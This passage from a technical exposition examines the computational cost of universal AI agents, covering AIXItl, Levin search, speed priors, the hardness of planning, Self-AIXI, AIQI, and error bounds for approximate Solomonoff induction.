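Since AIXI cannot be computed, Hutter looked for the best agent under a limit on computing. He first considered an agent that weighs only worlds with short, fast programs and searches every future in them. This agent does at least as well as any other that plans by exhaustive search, but Hutter dismissed this result as practically useless. A chess player that searches exhaustively, for example, plays very poorly when limited to a reasonable time.

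AIXItl searches through policies instead. The candidates are programs of at most $l$ bits that compute for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, averaged over all worlds with AIXI's weights. The agent follows the candidate with the highest estimate, so Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the true value. Otherwise, the agent would favor programs that overestimate their reward. Such proofs can exist even though the true value is incomputable, because that value is a sum of nonnegative contributions from infinitely many world programs, and the sum of those found so far is always a lower bound.

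The algorithm begins with a setup that it carries out only once.

1. Write down every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each of the others. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps, its claim counts as 0.

It then repeats two steps for as long as the agent lives.

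4. Run all remaining programs on the history so far, continuing from where their earlier computations stopped.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, and receive the next percept.

With 20 pulls left on the two levers, no policy is worth more than 11.6. A program that reports a value of 20 has no valid proof, so AIXItl never runs it. If one program always pulls L and reports 10, and another tries R first and reports 11.6, AIXItl tries R.

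Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits $l$ and $t$ whose proof fits into $l_P$ bits. AIXItl is itself a short program, since its length grows only with the logarithm of $l\cdot t\cdot l_P$. The expense is all in running it:

$$\text{setup: } O\bigl(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}\bigr)\qquad\qquad \text{each step: } O\bigl(2^l\cdot t\bigr)$$

At $l=1{,}000$ bits, the length of 125 characters of plain text, there are about $10^{301}$ programs. If each took a millionth of a second, a single decision would take about $10^{295}$ seconds, while the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. No physically possible computer could do this. Faster hardware barely helps, because doubling the speed increases the $l$ that is feasible in the same time by only one bit, and a computer a million times faster increases it by 20.

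The setup requires even more computation. A proof about a program has to contain a description of that program, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. With proofs of 10,000 bits, the setup takes on the order of $10^{3018}$ operations.

### Good programs without proofs

Hutter listed several limitations of AIXItl, and the amount of computation it needs is only one of them. AIXItl matches only programs that can justify their actions. In the lever example, if the program that tries R first can prove a claim of at most 9, AIXItl will follow the program that always pulls L, whose claim is 10, and lose 1.6 on average. Hutter doubted that a program of any complexity could find good actions without somehow justifying them. But he conceded that it might be impossible to translate this justification into a good estimate of reward within a reasonable time. A program's claims may also be valid but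 have no proof, or only a proof longer than $l_P$ bits.

AIXItl's proof requirement excludes much of what works in practice. A neural network may have won many chess games, but nobody has proved how much reward it will collect across all computable worlds. AIXItl could accept the network only if its claimed reward were close to zero.

AIXItl can also switch to a different program at every step, and each program has to continue what others have begun. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game in the middle. Changing players between games is usually better, so he expected less trouble in worlds made up of separate episodes.

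The construction reduces artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", which Hutter considered progress but not a practical solution. He thought it would almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality.

### Levin search

An older method, Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search, has the same factor but doesn't need the proofs. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring, where multiplying the factors is enough to confirm them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. If that program finds and checks a solution in $T$ steps, the search needs at most about $2^{\ell}\cdot T$ steps.

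The method counts as optimal because the factor depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. If a good factoring program has 200 bits, the factor is about $10^{60}$ whether the number to be factored has ten digits or ten thousand. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, states that searching in order of a quantity called $Kt$ is the fastest way to solve any search problem, to within a constant factor. For a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $T$ steps, $Kt$ is $\ell+\log_2 T$, so adding one bit to the program increases $Kt$ as much as doubling the running time.

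Planning does not fit Levin search well, because the search stops when a solution passes a check, and there is usually no quick check that an action was the best one available. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) lists reinforcement learning among the problems that nobody can put into the form Levin search requires. It also reports that researchers have nevertheless used Levin search carefully to solve some rather difficult machine learning problems.

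A search that improves a program gradually can avoid the factor only if it has enough knowledge of the problem's structure. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies searches, such as evolutionary methods and simulated annealing, that learn about a candidate only from its score, meaning how much of a given sequence it reproduces. These searches have trouble when several parts of a program must change together before the score improves, because until then every attempt gets the same score. Silva proves that the bits of structure in the problem plus the logarithm of the remaining search add up to at least a fixed fraction of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This fraction approaches one as the instruction set grows, so the lower bound comes close to Levin's upper bound, apart from the program's running time.

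### A factor of five and an enormous constant

Hutter did find a way to avoid the large factor for problems with an exact specification. His algorithm spends 10% of its time enumerating proofs that some program $p$ meets the specification within a time bound $t_p$. It spends another 10% calculating these bounds for the input $x$, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most

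$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

for every such program $p$, where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound itself. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two $n\times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ operations, and another known method takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$. Suppose there is an undiscovered program that provably multiplies the matrices in only $n^2\log n$ operations. For large enough matrices, Hutter's algorithm would already be at most about five times slower than this program.

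The difficulty is how large "large enough" is, because the constant $c_p$ is about $40\cdot 2^{\ell+1}\cdot\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, this is about $10^{309}$ steps. The exponential computation now comes at the beginning, instead of at every step like the factor $2^l$ in AIXItl. Hutter described the result as another warning against notation that hides constants. He notes that the algorithm has to spend these steps only once if it solves the same kind of problem repeatedly, and that better theorem provers than blind enumeration might reduce their number.

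He says his theorem is no help with poorly specified problems. Driving a car well is one of them, because nobody has written a formal specification that a proof could refer to.

### Priors that penalize slow programs

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 that slow programs should get less weight, and called the result the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant and analyzed both. Their version gives a sequence $x$ the weight

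$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\, x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum includes every program $p$ that prints $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes. A program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. All the sequences that no program can print within a trillion steps together have a probability of at most one in a trillion. Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length more heavily, with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, to within a constant factor.

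The two priors have different strengths. In the table, "polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Learns deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time | yes | yes |
| Learns random sequences with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time | unknown | yes |
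| Upper bound on computing time, in general | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Upper bound on computing time for a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

On a deterministic polynomial-time sequence, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. Solomonoff induction makes only finitely many errors, but the difference is small in practice because the logarithm grows slowly.

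Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general, and the proof uses the same argument as the one about AIXI. If a prior were computable in polynomial time, a fast program could compute each prediction and print the opposite symbol. A predictor using that prior would then be wrong at every step, but it should make only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

The polynomial entry in the table still grows exponentially with the length of the program behind the sequence. In Filan and colleagues' proof, the number of steps includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, this factor is about $10^{602}$. The entry counts as polynomial because the theorem describes how computing time grows with the length of the sequence and treats the length of the program as a constant.

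Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a predictor can run in polynomial time if it handles only certain sequences. A program must be able to compute their probabilities within a time limit chosen in advance, while reading a number of program bits that grows only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues criticize these limits as arbitrary, since the predictor may fail in a world slightly beyond them. But any practical system has to set some limits of this kind.

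### Counting work and reusing it

All these methods start their search with no information about which programs are promising. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from October, provides a way to measure how much prior knowledge is worth. It uses the work-bounded complexity of a task, which is the length of the shortest input that lets a given system reach a given level of performance using at most $w$ units of work. For a system that only runs programs to print a string, this quantity reduces to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes as the best compression possible when decompression must finish within a set time.

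Sunehag illustrates the trade between information and work with a search for one unknown string of $n$ bits. The system tests candidates one by one, and the input can reveal the first few bits. In the worst case, the number of bits it needs to succeed within $w$ tests is

$$K(w)=n-\lfloor\log_2 w\rfloor$$

Each revealed bit halves the number of tests the search may need. With $n=60$, the search takes up to $10^{18}$ tests with no hint and about a million with 40 bits revealed. This assumes a fixed procedure that tests strings in order, and a different method might be faster.

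Such information can come from earlier computation. A chess program with a table of solved endgames looks up positions that it would otherwise have to search. Sunehag also cites a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine found by searching, and that plays strongly without searching.

A program can also save work without storing past results. Sunehag considers a row of cells containing zeros and ones, where at every step each cell adds its right-hand neighbor's value to its own and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. Simulating one cell for 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. A short program gets the same result by adding two of the original values in the same way: the cell's own and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. This method works for any starting row, as long as the number of steps is a power of two.

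Sunehag calls success through sheer quantity of work "grind", and uses "grasp" for the level of performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and information. Improving grasp also takes work, which he treats separately as "acquisition depth", the least work needed to produce a system with the required ability. Training a network or building an endgame table can take far more work than any single use of it saves, so it reduces total work only if enough later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

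### From blind to informed search

The theorems rule out a program that acts exactly as AIXI does in every world, and a practical agent that finds its policy by trying all programs or all proofs in order of length. They do not rule out a search that starts with good guesses. In Levin search, the factor $2^\ell$ is one divided by the share of computing time given to the right program. If a system has learned to give that program one millionth of the time, the factor is a million, however long the program is. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) bases its definition of time for general problem solvers on Levin search, and cites earlier work in which learning reduces the search.

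A recent mathematical result suggests how far agents can narrow a search. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 88 hours. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens, so the agents cannot have found the proof by enumerating texts. Their training and shared intermediate results narrowed the search.

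In 2003, Hutter raised the possibility that evolution may have used an enormous amount of computation to shape human reasoning and stored the results in our genes. In that case, a short definition such as AIXI would leave out the most important part, and nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from it. Systems that learn from human text might acquire some of these results without repeating the computation, but they would depend on what people have written down.

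Proofs are also an easier target than plans because a program can check a formal proof line by line, so the agents could still succeed after many bad guesses. For most plans in the physical world, the only comparable check is to carry them out. To reject bad plans beforehand, an agent needs a model that predicts their consequences.

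## The cost of planning with a correct model

Suppose the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, so it has nothing left to learn about how the world works. Hutter sees no problem in principle with finding the best action in this case, provided that $\mu$ is computable and the numbers of actions, percepts and steps are finite. He also notes that perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computing power. On a real computer, the size of the search is still an obstacle.

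### Counting the futures

An agent with 2 actions and 4 percepts has 8 possible action-percept pairs at each step, so expectimax has $8^m$ paths to examine over a horizon of $m$ steps.

| Horizon | Paths | Time at a billion paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 | 0.00003 seconds |
| 10 | about $10^9$ | 1 second |
| 20 | about $10^{18}$ | 37 years |
| 100 | about $10^{90}$ | more than $10^{73}$ years |

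A computer a thousand times faster extends the feasible horizon by only about three steps. Hutter has in mind an agent that receives camera images, and such an agent has so many possible percepts that it could not finish searching even one step ahead.

Each path also takes time to evaluate. Hutter estimates that the total time is proportional to $|\mathcal{A}|^m|\mathcal{E}|^m\,t$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of actions and percepts and $t$ is the time the model takes to calculate a probability. A correct model can be slow. Hutter gives the examples of modeling a complex strategic opponent and modeling the chemistry of biomolecules.

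Chess shows why Hutter expected little of exhaustive search, even though the rules specify exactly what every move does. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. A program that checks a billion positions per second for three minutes can search about seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If it is rewarded only for winning, it cannot rank its moves unless one side can force a win within those seven.

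### Paths that lead to the same state

Many of these paths may repeat the same calculations. Suppose the environment has only 1,000 states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the action. The agent can then use dynamic programming, which works back from the horizon and stores one value per state at each step. For 100 steps, this takes 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 4 = 800,000 calculations, compared with $10^{90}$ paths for the full tree. A long horizon therefore does not by itself make planning require a large amount of computation.

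AIXI cannot save work in this way because it treats every history as a separate state. Ordinary descriptions of the world can also have too many states. A room with 100 switches has about $10^{30}$ states, even though a few lines are enough to describe it.

### Hidden states

Planning becomes harder still when the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from its percepts. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected result is PSPACE-complete in this situation. They assumed that the planner receives a complete table of states and probabilities and that the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

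PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Planning belongs to this class because expectimax can examine one path at a time, storing only the current path and the running totals along it, even when there are $10^{90}$ paths. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one, so a fast algorithm for planning would solve them all.

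The proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment. At the start, the environment secretly picks one condition from a long list. The agent and chance then take turns setting switches, and the agent loses if the final settings violate that condition. Because the agent doesn't see which condition was picked, it can be sure of winning only if it can satisfy every condition on the list, whatever chance does. Deciding whether this is possible was already known to be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

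Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it. A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions claimed refutations of this hypothesis in recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude. Even if the refutations are correct, they don't provide a fast algorithm for planning with hidden states, which is probably much harder than 3-SAT.

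Without a time limit, planning can become unsolvable even with a correct model. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every environment with hidden states, whether some plan eventually reaches its goal with more than a given probability. Discounting makes a good approximation computable because late rewards hardly count, though the exact question remains undecidable. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, all rewards after step 1,000 together can contribute at most about 0.004% of the maximum total.

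### Locks and parks

These theorems concern the hardest environments. Genewein and colleagues include complexity among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, but add that these limits are often worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation.

The number of plans a planner has to test depends on the proportion that are good enough, not on how many plans there are, and many tasks have many good solutions. There are about $10^{30}$ possible plans made of 100 choices between left and right. If the task is to open a combination lock, only one of them works, and a planner without further clues has to try a large share of them. Someone crossing a park has just as many possible sequences of left and right steps, but if one in 1,000 leads to the other side, a planner that tests 1,000 random sequences in its model has a 63% chance of finding one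 that does.

The walker can also see whether the far side is getting closer and can replan after a wrong turn, so the walker doesn't need to prepare for every contingency in advance. The environment in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proof gives no such signs of progress. Some practical tasks resemble it, such as decrypting a message without the key. The theorems do not show how common such tasks are.

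### Sampling

A planner can sample percepts instead of considering every one. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced sparse sampling, which uses a simulator to draw a fixed number $C$ of possible outcomes for each action. It repeats this after each outcome, then averages and maximizes as expectimax does. The number of paths is $(|\mathcal{A}|\,C)^m$. The $C$ needed for a given accuracy depends on the horizon and the number of actions, but not on the number of states or percepts.

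With 2 actions and 10 samples for each, an agent that receives camera images can look two steps ahead with 400 paths. Looking 20 steps ahead takes $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, paths. That is more than the $10^{18}$ that exhaustive search takes in the example with only 4 percepts. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that in the worst case, any planner that can only sample from a simulator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. In the lock example, almost every sample returns the same zero reward, so the planner can't use it to decide where to look next.

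Monte Carlo tree search draws more samples from the branches that have done well so far, which helps when rewards can guide the search. Veness and colleagues used it in their scaled-down approximation of AIXI. All these methods need a simulator that the planner can restart from any imagined situation.

### Value estimates

The search can also stop early if the agent has an estimate of what the remaining steps are worth. Take the two levers with 20 pulls left, and suppose that the environment has secretly chosen world G with a probability of 1/5. The agent needs the values of the three situations it could be in after one pull:

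- 19 if R has paid
- 9.5 if R has paid nothing
- 11 if it has pulled L and still knows nothing about R

Pulling R is then worth 0.2 + 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 11.6, and pulling L is worth 0.5 + 11 = 11.5. Given the values 19, 9.5 and 11, a one-step search finds the same action as a 20-step search.

The estimates must be accurate, however. If the agent values the situation after a successful pull of R at 18 instead of 19, it calculates the value of R as only 11.4 and pulls L. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, each choice can lower the expected total by up to $2\delta$, and $n$ choices can lower it by up to $2\delta n$. Over 100 pulls, the best expected total is 59.6, so guaranteeing at least 57 requires estimates accurate to within 0.013. This is again a worst case, since errors do harm only when they change which action the agent chooses.

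Game programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero get their estimates from earlier play. Catt and colleagues say that training a network on the results of search works well in practice, but that there is little theory about when it leads to an optimal policy.

### Plans made of larger steps

People usually plan a journey in large steps, such as walking to the station or taking a train, rather than as a sequence of muscle movements. Suppose an agent divides 100 small steps into five blocks of 20 and chooses one of 10 skills for each block, each with 4 possible results. It then has to consider $40^5$ paths, or about 100 million, compared with $10^{90}$ if it plans every small step separately.

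The agent must already have the skills, and a few possible results must be enough to describe what each skill does. It also can't follow any plan that changes course partway through a skill, unless it can interrupt the skill when something unexpected happens.

An agent can simplify states as well as actions by treating similar histories as the same state. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) cite a 2014 result by Hutter that any environment can be mapped to another with recurring, visible states, whose best policy is nearly optimal in the original. But the result does not explain how an agent could learn the mapping, and the work on learning such mappings does not address control. Hutter wrote in 2003 that there is no obvious universal measure of similarity between histories. An agent therefore has to discover which differences it can ignore in each kind of environment.

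### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, a universal agent that relies on learning instead of deep search. Like AIXI, it has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, but it also has a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following.

1. It updates the weights of the environments according to the latest percept and the weights of the policies according to its own latest action.
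2. For each possible action, it calculates the expected reward if it takes this action now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will.
3. It takes the action with the highest value.

The value in the second step is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of policies and environments, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the expected reward in environment $\nu$ for taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$. If the agent already knows $\mu$, only one environment remains in the sum.

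Self-AIXI maximizes only over the present action, while expectimax maximizes at every future step. This can save an enormous amount of computation, because each action's value becomes an average over futures, which an agent can estimate by simulating complete futures. With 10,000 simulations per action and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the typical error is at most 0.005, whatever the horizon. For 2 actions and 100 steps, this takes 2 million simulated steps. The estimate can miss rare events, since an outcome with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in any simulation.

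The lever example shows how an agent can replace search with predictions of its own actions. Suppose the agent plays many rounds of 20 pulls. Before each round, the environment secretly chooses between worlds G and B with the same odds as before, which the agent knows. At first, the agent expects to pull the levers at random after its next action, for an average of 0.35 per pull. Starting with R is then worth 0.2 + 19 × 0.35 = 6.85 and starting with L is worth 7.15, so it pulls L.

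Now suppose the agent occasionally pulls R by accident. If R gives a reward, it keeps pulling R, and if not, it goes back to L, because in each case that is the better choice for the next pull. After enough of these rounds, it correctly predicts that it will act this way, and it values starting with R at 11.6. It values starting with L at only 10, because it expects to stay with L. From then on, it starts each round with R, as expectimax would, even though it has never searched for the best action more than one step ahead.

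Without the accidents, the agent might never learn how it behaves after pulling R. It could keep expecting to act at random after R, and so always pull L. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that the agent doesn't stand to lose much more through later mistakes after an action it avoids than after the one it takes. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. Under this assumption, they prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero, with both values averaged over all environments in the mixture.

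Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, call the assumptions in this proof unjustified. They modify Self-AIXI to take random actions with a small probability, and prove that the modified agent comes within a chosen tolerance of optimal in the long run. Their proof does not use the assumption about avoided actions.

Both proofs still require the mixture of policies to include Self-AIXI's own policy, a condition that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls crucial. This condition is hard to meet because the agent computes its policy from the whole mixture, which makes that policy more complex than the policies that make up the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) meets it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the device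 itself. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

Catt and colleagues tested an approximation of Self-AIXI against an approximation of AIXI in five small environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee also removed the model of the environment. Their agent AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", directly predicts its own return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ steps.

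1. AIQI scales past returns to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds them down to one of $M$ levels. With 9 levels, a return of 0.5 becomes 4/9.
2. It inserts these returns into its history. A return is known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI inserts one at every $N$-th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $H=N=4$, it can use the returns from steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 when it chooses an action at step 21. It has $N$ predictors that take turns, so that one of them is ready at every step.
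3. Each predictor is a mixture of many candidates, and Bayes' rule adjusts their weights.
4. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that it acts at random with a small probability $\tau$.

Kim and Lee prove that, after some point, AIQI's value is almost certain to stay within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable from the same history. AIXI has no such guarantee because it can stop exploring too early. The main assumption, similar to Self-AIXI's, is that the candidates include the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, which depends on the predictors. A reflective oracle can again ensure that they do.

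The theorem gives no indication of how long the agent must spend learning, but it requires demanding settings. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, AIQI needs a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 levels of return and 1,307 predictors, and it may act at random only once in 10,000 steps. With two actions, the proof applies only once the prediction error is below about $10^{-1682}$, because AIQI tries actions it considers inferior only when it acts at random, and its chance of producing a particular sequence of 391 actions this way is about one in $10^{1682}$.

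The accuracy that the proof requires therefore also grows exponentially with the horizon. In practice, an agent may need far less accuracy. With the levers, a single accidental pull of R was enough to improve the policy, and a series of such improvements can lead to a good one. To open the combination lock, however, the agent would have to find the whole sequence by chance.

Without a model, AIQI also has difficulty learning from what others have done. Kim and Lee prove this with an example that is roughly as follows. A task has five steps and gives a reward of 1 if the agent gets all of them right and 0 if it starts and makes a mistake. Declining gives a reward of 0.3. In the records available to AIQI, those who started the task completed it only 15% of the time, so AIQI predicts a return of 0.15 for starting and declines. An agent with a correct model of the task would predict that it could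 complete all five steps itself and get 1.

Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, the program by Veness and colleagues that plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Both predict using context tree weighting, which averages over many possible patterns in the recent history. The agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a poker game with three cards, and a game of finding the goal on a 4×4 grid. Over eight runs of each game, AIQI performed better for the same amount of computing time.

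But AIQI had much more experience to learn from. It ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000, because each MC-AIXI-CTW decision took up to 200 simulations. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations on the grid to save time, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computing. The horizons were 4, 2 and 12 steps. The experiments therefore support learning over search when experience is easy to collect and the horizon is short, but they did not test long horizons.

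### Search now or learning beforehand

Genewein and colleagues cite both agents as evidence that prediction could in principle handle most of AIXI's computation. But pure Self-AIXI has to weigh all policies as well as all environments, so it is no more computable than AIXI. A practical version would need a predictor that covers many policies without evaluating each one, and Catt and colleagues suggest large language models as candidates.

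Like a table of chess endgames, the learning is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse it. In the lever game, a few lucky accidents improved every later round. When situations do not repeat exactly, the saving depends on whether the predictor detects what a new situation has in common with old ones.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, for some environments with hidden states, there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy with moderate time and memory, even after any amount of advance computation. If so, no training could store the answers to all such problems in a network of practical size, but a network might still store good answers to the problems that come up often.

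Unlike AIQI, an agent that knows $\mu$ can also practice in simulation. Chess programs learn from millions of games against themselves, and a lost game uses up only computing time. AIQI has to learn from real events, including the results of its random actions, so it can fall into a trap while it explores. Simulation avoids this risk only to the extent that it contains the same traps as the world.

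## How accurate a learned predictor must be

A practical agent has to learn its model of the world from data, usually with a neural network, and the learned model never exactly matches the mixture $\xi$ that AIXI uses. Two theoretical papers from October 2026 calculate how much this difference can worsen performance. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor that only observes, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends its results to an agent that plans. Both are preprints, and neither names a journal or conference that has reviewed it. Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them.

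### Why log loss leads to a mixture

The log loss of a prediction is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave the symbol that came next. It is 1 bit if $p$ is 1/2 and about 6.6 bits if $p$ is 1/100. Training repeats three steps: pick a task at random, generate a sequence from it, and adjust the network to lower its log loss on that sequence. The network receives the sequence without a label identifying the task.

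Suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin with two heads. Three quarters of all first tosses are then heads, so predicting heads with a probability of 3/4 gives the lowest average loss, 0.81 bits. Predicting heads with a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit. Two thirds of the sequences that begin with heads come from the two-headed coin, so after a first head, the best probability for a second is 5/6. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities if both coins start with a weight of 1/2.

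The same holds for any collection of tasks. If $\xi$ is the mixture of the tasks, weighted by how often each appears in training, and $\rho$ is the learned predictor, then the expected loss on a sequence of $n$ symbols is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x_{1:n})\bigr]=H(\xi_{1:n})+D(\xi_{1:n}\,\|\,\rho_{1:n})$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, the loss that no predictor can avoid without knowing the task. The second is the relative entropy, which is never negative and is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$. Pedro Ortega and colleagues made this argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). If the tasks are random programs, as in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), the ideal result approximates Solomonoff induction.

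A real network matches the mixture only if it is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested this on tasks for which they could calculate the correct answer. In one task, every sequence used a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After seeing some of the pairs, an ideal predictor spreads its probability evenly over the remaining outputs. The researchers trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on only 100,000 of the roughly $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings, so it could not have memorized them all. Its uncertainty matched the ideal predictor's to within about a thousandth of a bit.

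Large language models approximate Bayesian prediction less closely. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found that frontier models responded to evidence roughly as a Bayesian predictor would, but with errors about 55 times as large as those of a small network trained for the task. They call this number directional because they could see only the models' five most likely answers and took few samples. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review in *Entropy* by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, cites a finding by Falck and colleagues that leading models systematically fail a test that a Bayesian predictor must pass when the order of the data carries no information. The test requires that a prediction not change on average when the next observation arrives.

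### The approximation gap

The approximation gap $\eta$, the second term in the equation, is the learned predictor's total expected log loss over a whole history, in bits, minus that of the ideal mixture. Small losses add up, so a network that loses an extra thousandth of a bit per symbol has a gap of 1,000 bits after a million symbols.

More training cannot always close the gap. Suppose a sequence starts with a coin flip and repeats the result much later. If the network no longer has access to the first flip, it loses one bit at the repetition, however long it trains. Suwandi proves that the smallest gap such a network can reach equals the information it loses in this way.

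He also proves that no single computable predictor can keep its gap to a universal mixture below a fixed limit forever. The proof again uses a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step. After $n$ steps, the gap must be at least $0.68\,wn - 1$ bits, where $w$ is the weight of the contradicting sequence. This matters little in practice because $w$ could be as small as about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ for a network that takes a billion bits to describe.

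### Errors in a rare environment

Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error in an environment $\mu$ is proportional to $K(\mu)$. Li and Teng prove that a predictor with a gap of $\eta$ can do much worse. Its total squared error $S$ satisfies

$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of $\mu$. For the universal prior, this is of order $K(\mu)+\eta\cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$. The second term arises because $\mu$ supplies only a share $w_\mu$ of the training sequences. If one sequence in a million comes from $\mu$, an extra loss of 1,000 bits on each of those sequences adds only 0.001 bits to the average.

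For $\eta=0.001$ bits, and ignoring constants, the two terms compare as follows.

| $K(\mu)$ in bits | Bound for the exact mixture | Added by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 21 | 1 million |
| 40 | 28 | 1 billion |

For a 1,000-bit environment, the gap would have to be about $10^{-301}$ bits to keep the added term near 1, and no training could achieve that. But the theorem holds for any mixture, and a practical network doesn't train on all programs equally. If one training sequence in a thousand comes from the robot's future house, $w_\mu$ is 1/1,000 however long the house's description is, and the added term is again about 1.

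Li and Teng also show that the penalty is real, by constructing a predictor that pays it.

1. Let $\mu$ always produce the same sequence: $m$ ones, a zero, $m$ bits without any pattern, and then zeros forever. Call everything before the endless zeros $y$, and let $q$ be the probability that the mixture gives to $y$. Because the $m$ middle bits have no pattern, any program that produces $y$ needs at least about $m$ bits, and $q$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
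2. Take the exact mixture and change only its predictions after $y$. For the first $N$ of the zeros, the new predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.
3. Each changed prediction costs at most one bit, and under the mixture it comes up with a probability of at most $q$. The gap is therefore at most $qN$, so $N$ can be as large as $\eta/q$.
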